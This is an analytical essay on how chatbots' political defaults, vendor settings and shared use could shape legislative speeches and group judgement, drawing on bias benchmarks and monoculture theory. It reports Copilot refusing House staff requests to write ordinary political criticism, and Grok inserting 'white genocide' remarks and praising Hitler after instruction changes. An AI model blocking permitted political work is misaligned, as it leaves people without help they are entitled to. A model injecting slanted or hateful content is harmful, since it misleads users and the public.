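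The participants in these experiments were mostly expressing their own opinions, with nothing at stake. A legislator's aide writes in someone else's name, usually to a known party position, and a superior reads the result. The shift to neutrality is therefore the finding least likely to carry over to an aide's work. A member would reject a speech that was meant to oppose the housing bill but ended up undecided. The shift could go uncorrected where the party has no position, for instance in questions to a committee witness or a reply to a constituent about a local planning dispute.

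The party line leaves open the reasons a speech gives, and the experiments are a better guide to how a model affects those. Röttger and colleagues' bullet-point test, which gave the model a position and some reasons, is probably the closest to an aide's request. If aides accept drafts as readily as the writers in that study did, speeches in the chamber will largely keep the model's emphasis and confident tone. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more carefully when their reputation or job depends on the text.

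Evidence from one profession suggests that scrutiny does not always stop people from submitting AI-written text. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews of research papers for a major AI conference in 2026. The conference forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI, and senior colleagues could see who had written each one. The detector Pangram still classified 21 per cent of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers compared about 9,000 of these with human reviews of the same papers. Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to criticise a paper for being unclear, while the AI reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. Scores were also higher in the AI reviews, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 in the human reviews, a much smaller difference than the "full point" reported in the paper's abstract.

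This comparison leaves out reviewers who thoroughly rewrote their AI text, because the detector would have missed them. It also can't separate the model's effect from the habits of reviewers who break the rules. Still, it shows that experts submitted AI text under their own names to people whose opinion mattered to them, and that this text reflected different standards.

A superior can also catch some faults more easily than others. A chief of staff who knows the bill will spot a wrong figure or a sentence that contradicts party policy. But the chief of staff sees only one office's draft, so review within an office can make each speech more accurate without making the speeches any less alike.

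The attitude experiments are harder to apply to aides. Aides often hold firm views, which might protect them, though participants' views moved even on the death penalty. An aide who argues a position for an employer also has less reason to infer a personal opinion from the text. But an aide starts with no opinion on many technical political questions, such as how to phase out a subsidy. An aide may also draft with the same model every day for years, which could make its habits easier to recognise or make its way of framing an issue seem like the natural one.

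## Which way defaults lean, and what happens when a vendor changes them

A chatbot can narrow the range of positions in political speeches or make them lean by shifting their average, and either can happen without the other. Suppose four members' speeches on a housing bill score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 (full opposition) to 100 (full support). If a chatbot moved the scores to 44, 48, 52 and 56, the range would narrow, but the average would still be 50 and the members would still be evenly divided. If it moved them to 30, 50, 70 and 90, the speeches would lean towards support, with an average of 60, but would be as spread out as before.

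Members' individual quirks mostly cancel out in an average. If speeches scatter independently with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 100 speeches typically varies by 3 points through chance, and the average of 10,000 by only 0.3. A lean that many speakers take from one source does not shrink in this way, because it moves all their speeches in the same direction. Its size is a simple product:

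shift in the chamber's average = adoption share × vendor's share of AI drafts × shift per text

The shift per text is the difference between the finished speech and the one the member would have given without the model. Suppose AI drafts 20 per cent of speeches, one vendor's models draft 60 per cent of those, and each speech those models draft shifts 10 points in favour of the bill. The chamber's average then moves by 0.2 × 0.6 × 10, or 1.2 points. That would be undetectable in a debate of 100 speeches, but over 10,000 speeches it would be four times the typical chance variation in the average.

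The shift could be much larger on a technical bill where most members have no firm view. If AI drafted 60 per cent of the speeches and each shifted by 20 points, the same vendor would move the average by 7.2 points.

With several vendors, the total shift is the sum of the products calculated for each vendor. If the rivals' models also lean by 10 points in the same direction, the total in the first example is 2 points, regardless of how the vendors divide the market. If the models lean in opposite directions, much of the effect cancels out. Whether rival models lean the same way therefore matters as much as one vendor's market share.

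### What models write when nobody picks a side

In the weeks before Sweden's parliamentary election on 13 September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested the models behind the six chatbots that Swedish voters use most. They took 97 proposals, such as an aviation tax, from online voting guides that match people with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 requests in Swedish for texts such as speeches, opinion pieces and policy briefs. Each request had three versions, which called the proposal a good idea, called it a bad idea, or did neither, for a total of 24,717 prompts per model.

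Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text as wholly or mostly supportive, neutral, mostly or wholly opposed, or a refusal. The table shows how many of the 107 proposals produced the same kind of text at least half the time when the request did not call the proposal good or bad. The last column shows how closely each model's ranking of the proposals matched the other five models' rankings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

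| Model | Mostly wrote wholly supportive texts | Mostly wrote neutral texts | Average correlation with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT Chat Latest) | 2 | 77 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 22 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0.63 |

No model wrote mostly opposing texts about any proposal, which is suspicious because the proposals pointed in different political directions. On a scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The wording of the requests probably explains much of this. The paper's example of a neutral request is for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already takes a side. The supportive counts therefore partly measure how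 readily a model supports whatever proposal the user mentions.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested for this problem with two sets of prompts. One set inserted a phrase about the issue into a fixed template, as the Swedish study did. Claude wrote the other set to resemble real users' requests. The same model could appear to lean differently depending on the set. Templates exaggerated its lean in the direction of the inserted phrase, especially when the prompt was meant to be neutral. AI judges were also much better than people at telling the templates from real requests, so a model may be able to identify them as a test, although Chalkidis did not establish that this changes its answers.

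Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model received the same wording. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. ChatGPT differed mainly by writing balanced texts. Grok differed in direction, most of all on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, where it scored +1.2 while the other five averaged about zero. It was also more favourable than the others to banning burqas in public and to life sentences for teenagers, and it opposed a third legal gender. An office that switched from Claude to DeepSeek would probably keep much the same lean, but one that switched to Grok might not.

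The study is poor evidence that models favour a party. The Social Democrats came out closest to all six models, but Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates, and ChatGPT to the Centre Party, and no difference between parties was statistically significant. Even the ranking may be an artefact of the scoring, because the voting guides scored every party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that was neutral on everything would therefore come out closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. People had also not yet finished checking a sample of Gemini's classifications.

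### The American pattern

The Swedish researchers borrowed their method from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which collected 212 political issues and 3,916 writing templates from real chatbot conversations. In late 2024, Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute. Their neutral prompts mostly named a topic, such as "AI regulation", without proposing anything, so they were less leading than the Swedish ones.

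Every model had a consistent stance, often a neutral one, on at least 70 per cent of the issues. A stance counted as consistent if at least half of the model's texts on that issue fell into the same category. GPT-4o mini, for example, rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion but consistently supported gender-inclusive language, though both issues divide Americans.

For 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the models' answers with those of Democratic and Republican voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers record their views. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of them. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposes a policy) to +1 (everyone supports it), the average gap was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The models were not simply copying Democratic voters, who were evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored around −0.5. The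 site's volunteers may not be typical voters, and the 20 issues may not be typical of American politics.

The eight models, which did not include Grok, had very similar stances but were not interchangeable. The researchers scored the difference between two models' mixes of stances from 0 (identical) to 1, and even the least similar pair averaged only 0.02. If there were only two stances, for and against, 0.02 would be roughly the difference between supporting a policy in 50 per cent of texts and in 66 per cent.

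Readers also notice a political lean in models' answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, followed by xAI's. On average, they saw Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

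Hall acknowledges that readers may take an accurate statement for a partisan one, so perceived slant can differ from actual lean. Such findings can also become outdated quickly. In 2025 American readers rated xAI's models as clearly left-leaning, but in 2026 Grok took the most conservative positions of the six models in the Swedish study. The two studies used different languages, questions and measures, so we can't use them to measure how far Grok itself moved.

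### Why questionnaires are weak evidence

Many claims about the politics of AI come from forced-choice questionnaires. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which asks whether respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models gave different answers when researchers paraphrased the statements, changed how they forced a choice, or let the models answer freely. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on politically neutral text could move a model's score as much as fine-tuning on political text. Reading neutral text such as mathematical formulae would not change a person's politics, so the test may not measure anything comparable in a model.

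A model's political leaning on one test may not predict its leaning on another. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates also answer. The models generally agreed most with parties on the left. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums and asked them to vote yes or no on each. This time most of the eight models that answered agreed most with the centre parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes.

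The referendum result also has a weakness, because GPT-5.4 may have reproduced many of the outcomes from its training data. The votes took place between 2021 and early 2026, and the model matched the real outcome in 47 of the 48, including 12 of the 13 close ones. A model that repeats past results will match the positions of whichever parties tend to win. Grok voted no 45 times and rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often, which looks more like a bias toward the status quo than toward either political side.

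Neither of Barmettler's tests involved writing. Speeches written by a model can differ in how much they hedge, which reasons they give and what they put first, and a yes-or-no answer shows none of this. Writing tests such as *IssueBench* are much closer to what an aide does, despite the problem of leading templates.

### What vendors measure

Vendors also test their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage, stating political opinions as the model's own and amplifying the user's anger. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias. Emotionally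 liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than emotionally conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all replies, including recipes and computer code, so if one reply in a thousand were a political draft, up to a tenth of those drafts could be biased without exceeding OpenAI's figure. OpenAI chose the definition of bias and used its own model to grade the replies. The press critique *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* adds that the company does not specify who wrote the questions.

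Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is more relevant to a party's speechwriter, because its 1,350 pairs of prompts include requests to argue for one side, such as persuasive essays for opposing healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped both sides with equal depth and evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, the two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6.

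A high score does not rule out a lean in the default. A model could argue equally well for and against rent control on request and still favour it whenever a user asked just for "a speech on rent control". The comparison between companies is also rough, because Anthropic tested its own models with the Claude app's system prompt but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

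An AI grader could favour its own vendor's models, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with the original grader on 92 per cent of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 85 per cent in a similar exercise. The two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such replies as unfair.

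### One setting, many speakers

A vendor can also change what thousands of users receive by changing one default setting. The clearest example in a legislature is Copilot in the US House of Representatives, where the licences came with a built-in restriction on political criticism. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a staffer showed reporters a reply in which Copilot refused to write anything that "criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups", including tweets attacking Democrats or Republicans.

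The restriction applies to both parties but probably affects them unequally. A party in power spends much of its time defending its record, while the opposition's job is largely to criticise the people responsible. A minority member who wants to blame the administration for rising rents will run into the refusal more often than a majority member who wants to praise its housing policy. The wording still allows members to attack a policy without naming its sponsors, which some voters might consider an improvement.

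A refusal, unlike a lean, adds no slanted text to the record, and the aide notices it at once. House staff can then write the attack themselves or use another company's model. The restriction would matter more in a legislature where Copilot was the only approved tool and members had no speechwriters.

Changes to Grok show how little text can alter a model's politics for everyone who uses it. In May 2025, its account on X inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised, blamed instructions that had been active for about 16 hours, and removed them.

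Neither incident required retraining the model, and both ended quickly because the replies were bizarre and anyone on X could read them. An office's drafts are private, so if a new instruction made every housing speech slightly more sceptical of rent control, the public would have no drafts to compare.

Most changes are routine. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users on its free and cheapest plans a new default model (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). The ChatGPT model in the Swedish study dated from May, so many Swedes were probably using a different one by election day. The researchers also sent their prompts through a service for developers rather than the chatbots' own apps. Claude's app adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation, but companies that build their own products on Claude do not have to. Two offices could therefore use the same Claude model and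 get different defaults.

### Government pressure

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as ideological dogma. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* points out that the order's definition of bias supports the government's own position on contested issues. A vendor could satisfy the order by moving its defaults towards the administration's views and calling the result neutral.

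Three months later, it was still unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). In its December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to judge compliance mainly from vendors' documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions. That leaves vendors considerable freedom to decide what neutrality means.

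The order covers federal agencies, not Congress, and does not regulate what vendors sell to others. It could still affect other users, because maintaining a separate model for the government costs money and vendors may prefer to sell everyone the same one. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality work as the administration's campaign intensified. But Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order cannot be the original reason for that training.

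China regulates models' political content directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that undermines state power or national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment.

These rules may explain the largest differences between models in *IssueBench*. On internet restrictions in China, Alibaba's Qwen often wrote neutral texts, while the other models wrote clearly critical ones. On China's political system, Qwen wrote mostly positive texts and almost never negative ones. The researchers suggest that the setting in which each company developed its model may have shaped these stances, but they could not separate the effect of regulation from other influences, such as Chinese training data.

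Outside such topics, a model's country of origin seems to matter little. DeepSeek's positions on Swedish issues were close to Claude's, and Barmettler found no link between a developer's country and its models' answers to the Swiss questionnaire. A councillor using a Chinese model has little reason to worry about Beijing's rules when drafting a speech on parking, but does have reason to worry when drafting a motion on trade with China.

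### Accident, caution and steering

A lean can develop without anyone intending it. That is the most plausible explanation for the lean *IssueBench* found, because rival companies in two countries are unlikely to have chosen the same position on gender-inclusive language. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that Ceron and colleagues classified the political content of training data and found that most of it leaned left. Post-training may add to the lean. *IssueBench* cites Fulay and colleagues, who found that models trained to be truthful tended to lean left, and suggests that models may support same-sex marriage because their developers taught them to encourage fairness and kindness.

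Later training can also change a model's politics by accident. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can shift a model's political answers. An update meant to improve a model's tone could shift its default positions on housing policy, and the vendor might not notice unless it tested for the change.

Commercial caution produces refusals and bland text more often than a political lean. A company that sells to both parties has good reason to avoid a chatbot that insults one of them. Copilot's restriction fits this explanation, as do ChatGPT's balanced Swedish texts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal to answer 98 per cent of Barmettler's main referendum questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits mass campaign messages for or against candidates, parties or ballot measures, but permits campaigns to use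 ChatGPT for everyday writing.

Users also seem to reward caution. When Hall and colleagues told models to be neutral, readers considered the answers better and were more willing to use the model. But those readers wanted information, while a member who has to speak against a bill needs an argument, which a cautious model may weaken.

Evidence of deliberate steering towards a political side is rarer. The clearest case is Grok, which was instructed to avoid "woke" answers. Its positions on Swedish migration and crime policy are what one would expect from such steering, but different training data could also have produced them.

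Anthropic has also deliberately steered Claude towards the middle, rewarding it in training for answers that reveal neither a conservative nor a liberal outlook. Most users would probably prefer that to a partisan model, but somebody has to decide which positions count as the middle. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers who measured perceived slant, argues that technology executives will make such decisions until better measures exist. The article describes competition between models with different, informed political views as a hopeful possibility. On the evidence so far, most models are too similar to offer that choice.

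Accident probably explains most of the lean that models share, and caution probably explains most of their refusals and hedging. Steering could do the most harm, because whoever controls a setting can choose which issue to target and when. Outsiders would also struggle to tell subtle steering from accident.

### Can users correct a lean?

Users can override a default by saying what they want. When the Swedish researchers called a proposal a good idea, each model supported it in 83 to 93 per cent of its texts on average, and when they called it a bad idea, each model opposed it in at least 97 per cent. An aide who states their party's position will therefore usually get a draft that agrees with it. The shift per text in the formula is then close to zero, and so is the effect on the balance of support in the chamber.

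This is a strong reply to fears that one vendor could turn a party's speeches against its own policies, but it is weaker where the writer does not specify a side. Models can also follow such an instruction only partly. When *IssueBench* asked GPT-4o mini for texts in favour of something, the model typically added points against it on 77 of the 212 issues. The more strongly the model favoured something by default, the harder it was to make it write a wholly negative text. A model told which side to take also still chooses the reasons, unless the aide supplies them. One House office has been exploring a fuller remedy by giving the model the member's past statements so that it writes in the member's voice.

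Switching vendors helps with refusals, but it helps less with a lean that most vendors share. An aide would also first have to suspect a lean, and most people in the experiments with slanted writing assistants did not suspect one.

Users will quickly notice a crude change, as they did with Grok, but not a small one. Suppose an update raises the share of drafts that support rent control from 50 to 55 per cent. Someone would need about 1,600 drafts from before the update and 1,600 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, and no legislator's office writes that many speeches on rent control. Researchers can generate the drafts cheaply, but they have to do so for each new version, and their results may come too late for voters to use. The Swedish results came out sixteen days after the election.

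## What a shared source does to a group's judgement

A shared model can make a group's decisions worse even if it favors no side and is more accurate than any of its users. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for hiring, the setting for most monoculture theory. In their setup, two companies each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a program that a vendor sells to both. The program is more accurate than either staff, but it gives both companies the same ranking. The companies then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

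### A better program that leaves both companies worse off

In an invented example of how this goes wrong, one candidate is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A company's own staff rank the excellent candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The program ranks that candidate first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and third 15 per cent.

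If both companies rely on their own staff, the company that hires first gets the excellent candidate 60 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the other company's staff make their own assessment and prefer the excellent candidate to the remaining poor one 70 per cent of the time. One of the companies therefore hires the excellent candidate in 60 + 40 × 0.7, or 88 per cent of cases. If both companies use the program, the company that hires second gets the program's second choice without a new assessment, and the excellent candidate is hired in only 85 per cent of cases.

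Each company still has good reason to buy the program. The table shows a company's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| Company uses the program | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The program is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies buy it, and each one's chance of hiring the excellent candidate falls from 44 to 42.5 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower. The two companies together do best if only one buys the program, because one of them then hires the excellent candidate 91 per cent of the time.

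Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the companies' staff are, some more accurate program will have this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either is better on average than that ranking's second choice. The other is that the company that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The first condition implies that a committee with two posts to fill should hire its favourite and rank the others afresh the next day, instead of hiring its runner-up.

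Whether the conditions hold depends on the kinds of mistakes in the rankings. They always hold in one standard model of ranking errors, but in another, called Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, the company that hires second does better using the same ranking as its rival than using an equally accurate one of its own.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one case with three candidates, sharing the program lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4 per cent. In another, with three companies, each gets an average value of 0.551 with the program and 0.552 without it. When two companies share a program that is accurate enough, both are better off. But a small loss can last a long time because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, no sudden failure draws attention to it.

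### How large the loss can get

The loss can be larger when there are many employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a market where each employer's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error. If employers evaluate applicants separately, an applicant gets a job when their highest score is above a cutoff. With enough employers, almost every applicant's highest score includes a large positive error of about the same size, so true value decides who clears the cutoff, and almost all the jobs go to the best applicants. If employers share one evaluation, a single large negative error can shut a strong applicant out everywhere.

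This result requires very large errors to be rare. Peng and Garg found in later work that if such errors are common enough, employers who evaluate applicants separately can end up picking them at random. Sharing an evaluation also gives more applicants their first choice of employer. It doesn't change how many are left without a job, because the number of jobs is fixed.

In Peng and Garg's model, employers can't choose how to evaluate applicants. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) let them choose in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) They proved that if no company would gain by switching its source of advice, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources. This holds for any number of companies and sources.

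The proof compares the people the companies actually hire with the people they would hire under the best possible choices. If at least half of the total value of the best hires lies in people whom rivals have already hired by the time a company would want them, the actual choices already capture at least half of the value. Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in people who are still available. Companies could get that much by switching sources one at a time, and since none wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

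The guarantee requires every source to rank any two candidates correctly at least as often as wrongly. If sources can have any kind of bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of companies. Even when sources meet the requirement, losing half of the value would be serious, but the example that comes close to that loss is contrived. Its source always finds the best candidate and ranks everyone else at random.

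Hedden and Raghavan add that companies' separate judgements are less independent than in these models. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with foreign accents, so a second company often repeats the first one's mistake. They also point out that a shared program can combine many separate judgements. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a program that averaged every company's estimates did best, separate judgements came a close second, and a program with only one estimate did worst. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining judgements is always practical, since somebody would have to collect them all. The same difficulty arises with a chatbot in a parliament, because it can't use what the member who ran a hostel saw there unless that member types it in.

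### How many independent voices a chamber has

Members of a legislature also make estimates, for instance of what a housing subsidy will cost. Suppose n members each make an estimate, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all the estimates then has an error variance of

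σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voices:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of 0.1, 100 members count as about nine independent voices, and at 0.3 they count as about three. Adding members barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent voices cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. The 650-member House of Commons would still count as fewer than ten voices at a correlation of 0.1.

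Even partial adoption has a large effect. Suppose 60 of 100 members use one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, while the other 40 make independent errors. The average judgement of all 100 is then about as accurate as that of nine independent members, so the 40 would do better by themselves. Including the model's users makes the average worse because their shared error outweighs what the others know.

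A group's accuracy depends on how accurate its members are as well as on the number of voices, and a shared model can make each member more accurate. Suppose members working alone are typically wrong by £100 million. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates is typically wrong by £10 million. Now suppose a shared model halves each member's typical error but creates a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. The average is then typically wrong by about £28 million, so the chamber is much less accurate even though every member has improved.

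Real members' errors aren't independent even before the model arrives, since members read the same newspapers and official forecasts. If those errors already had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be wrong by about £55 million. A model that halved individual errors would reduce that to £39 million even if it doubled the correlation. In a large group the variance of the average is close to σ²r, so a shared source helps if it reduces σ² by a larger factor than it increases r.

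### Votes and opinion leaders

The best-known argument that large groups judge well is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more than half the time, and their chances of being right are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives the example of voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time. The majority is right 62 per cent of the time in a group of 250 such voters, and 98 per cent of the time in a group of 10,000.

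Correlation removes much of this advantage. If 101 members are each right 60 per cent of the time and vote independently, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. With nine such members, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time, and with three, 65 per cent. The figures for these smaller groups are only a rough guide to a correlated chamber, because the correlation between pairs of voters doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right.

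A group can become much less reliable even if only a minority of its members follow one source. Suppose 30 of the 101 members always vote as a chatbot recommends, and the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, far more often than they were before. When it is wrong, the other 71 members rarely outvote them. The majority is then right only a little over 80 per cent of the time, instead of 98. If more than half follow the chatbot, the chamber is exactly as reliable as the chatbot.

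Voters can make correlated mistakes without copying anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot can stop votes from influencing one another, but people still share evidence, concepts and methods. A misleading report that fools one voter will probably fool others too. In one version of the jury theorem, even an unlimited number of voters is only as reliable as the facts they share. Adding voters cancels out individual mistakes but can't correct for evidence that misleads most of them.

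Later researchers worked out how much correlation the theorem allows. Ladha showed in 1992 that large groups still approach certainty if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved a more general result for suitably chosen voting rules, which requires the average covariance between voters to become small as the population grows. A shared model could break that condition, because the share of pairs in which both members use it stays about the same as the chamber grows. If 60 per cent of members use the model, that share is about 36 per cent.

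Voters can follow a common source without their mistakes becoming correlated. Estlund describes two voters and an opinion leader who is right 80 per cent of the time. Each voter agrees with the leader 60 per cent of the time and is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent without deferring to the leader. The voters are still independent in the sense the theorem requires, because knowing that one is right doesn't change the chance that the other is. If the same held for 101 voters, deference would raise the chance that the majority is right from about 84 to 98 per cent.

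Voters get this benefit only if they are better than chance at recognising when the leader is wrong. If Estlund's voters picked the 60 per cent at random, they would be right only 56 per cent of the time and would no longer be independent. In another of Estlund's examples, someone votes with the New York Times editorials seven times out of ten. This works well if the reader can detect the paper's blind spots, but not if the three disagreements are arbitrary. The difference matters because, in Estlund's example of 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader, the effective number of voters could be anywhere from about 20 to about 9,980.

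In the writing experiments, most participants missed a slant or left their drafts unedited, which suggests that people defer to AI rather blindly. But the participants were writing short texts, not voting, and an experienced member may learn which subjects a model handles badly. To learn this, the member would need to find out when the model had been wrong, which is easier for a cost forecast than for a speech.

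### Arguments that nobody raises

The jury theorem starts with the options already on the ballot. Before a vote, members also have to think of options and find reasons for and against them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups gain most from deliberation when their members have different sources of information, because they then have more to tell one another. For this stage, the useful measure is coverage, the chance that at least one member raises a given argument or option. If each of n members independently raises it with probability p, coverage is

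1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the earlier rainwater example, where each of 100 offices had a 2 per cent chance of raising the argument, coverage was 87 per cent. If 60 members use a model that never offers the argument and add nothing themselves, only the other 40 might raise it, and coverage falls to 55 per cent. The table shows that this mainly affects rare arguments.

| Chance that a member writing alone raises it | Coverage if all 100 write alone | Coverage if 60 use a model that never offers it |
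|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 99% | 87% |
| 2% | 87% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 18% |

If each member had a 2 per cent chance of raising each of 50 arguments, the chamber would hear about 43 of them without the model and 28 with it.

Models can also increase coverage. If the model included the rainwater argument in 5 per cent of drafts, coverage would rise to 98 per cent. Users can make up for a model's omissions too. If they added the rainwater argument themselves half as often as other members do, coverage would be 76 per cent instead of 55.

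A model's average performance can hide a loss of coverage. Suppose all 100 members use a model that includes each of half the rare arguments in 4 per cent of drafts and never includes the other half. On average, a rare argument still appears in 2 per cent of drafts, the same rate as when people write their own. But the chamber almost always hears the arguments the model includes and no others, so the average share of rare arguments it hears falls from 87 to 49 per cent. A single model's omissions are the same for all its users, while people overlook different things. Using several vendors would help less than expected, because rival models tend to miss the same arguments.

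Omissions can also prevent a group from learning over time. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people who choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, an unlucky start can lead them all to abandon the better option for good. Separate groups that see only their own members' results are less likely to all make this mistake. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to identify the better option.

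In politics, a party might try two arguments for a housing bill and drop the one that gets a poor reception the first few times. If every office takes its advice from a tool that tracks what worked before, nobody will try the dropped argument again. The theorem fits speech better than hiring in one respect, because it applies where any number of people can choose the same option. But most parliaments have some members who ignore recommendations or like taking risks, and Hedden and Raghavan note that a few such people can explore enough for everybody.

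### Does diversity beat ability?

People who defend varied groups often cite a stronger claim, that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. It comes from a 2004 paper by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In their simulation, solvers search for the highest of many random values arranged around a circle. Each solver has a few step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 9, and moves forward by one of them whenever that leads to a higher value. When one solver gets stuck, the next continues from the same place. Groups of randomly chosen solvers did better on average than groups of the solvers who scored highest alone. The top scorers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

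Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, but that wherever the search gets stuck short of it, some solver can make an improvement. The top performers from a large enough pool will all be copies of the single best type of solver. A large random group will contain every type, so it will always reach the best solution.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the theorem and how people used it. Thompson argued that the theorem, stated plainly, is trivial because it compares copies of one imperfect solver with a group that, by assumption, can always improve on a wrong answer. In Thompson's view, the simulation mainly shows that adding randomness can help a search. Neither result shows that a diverse group of people will generally make better decisions than a group of experts.

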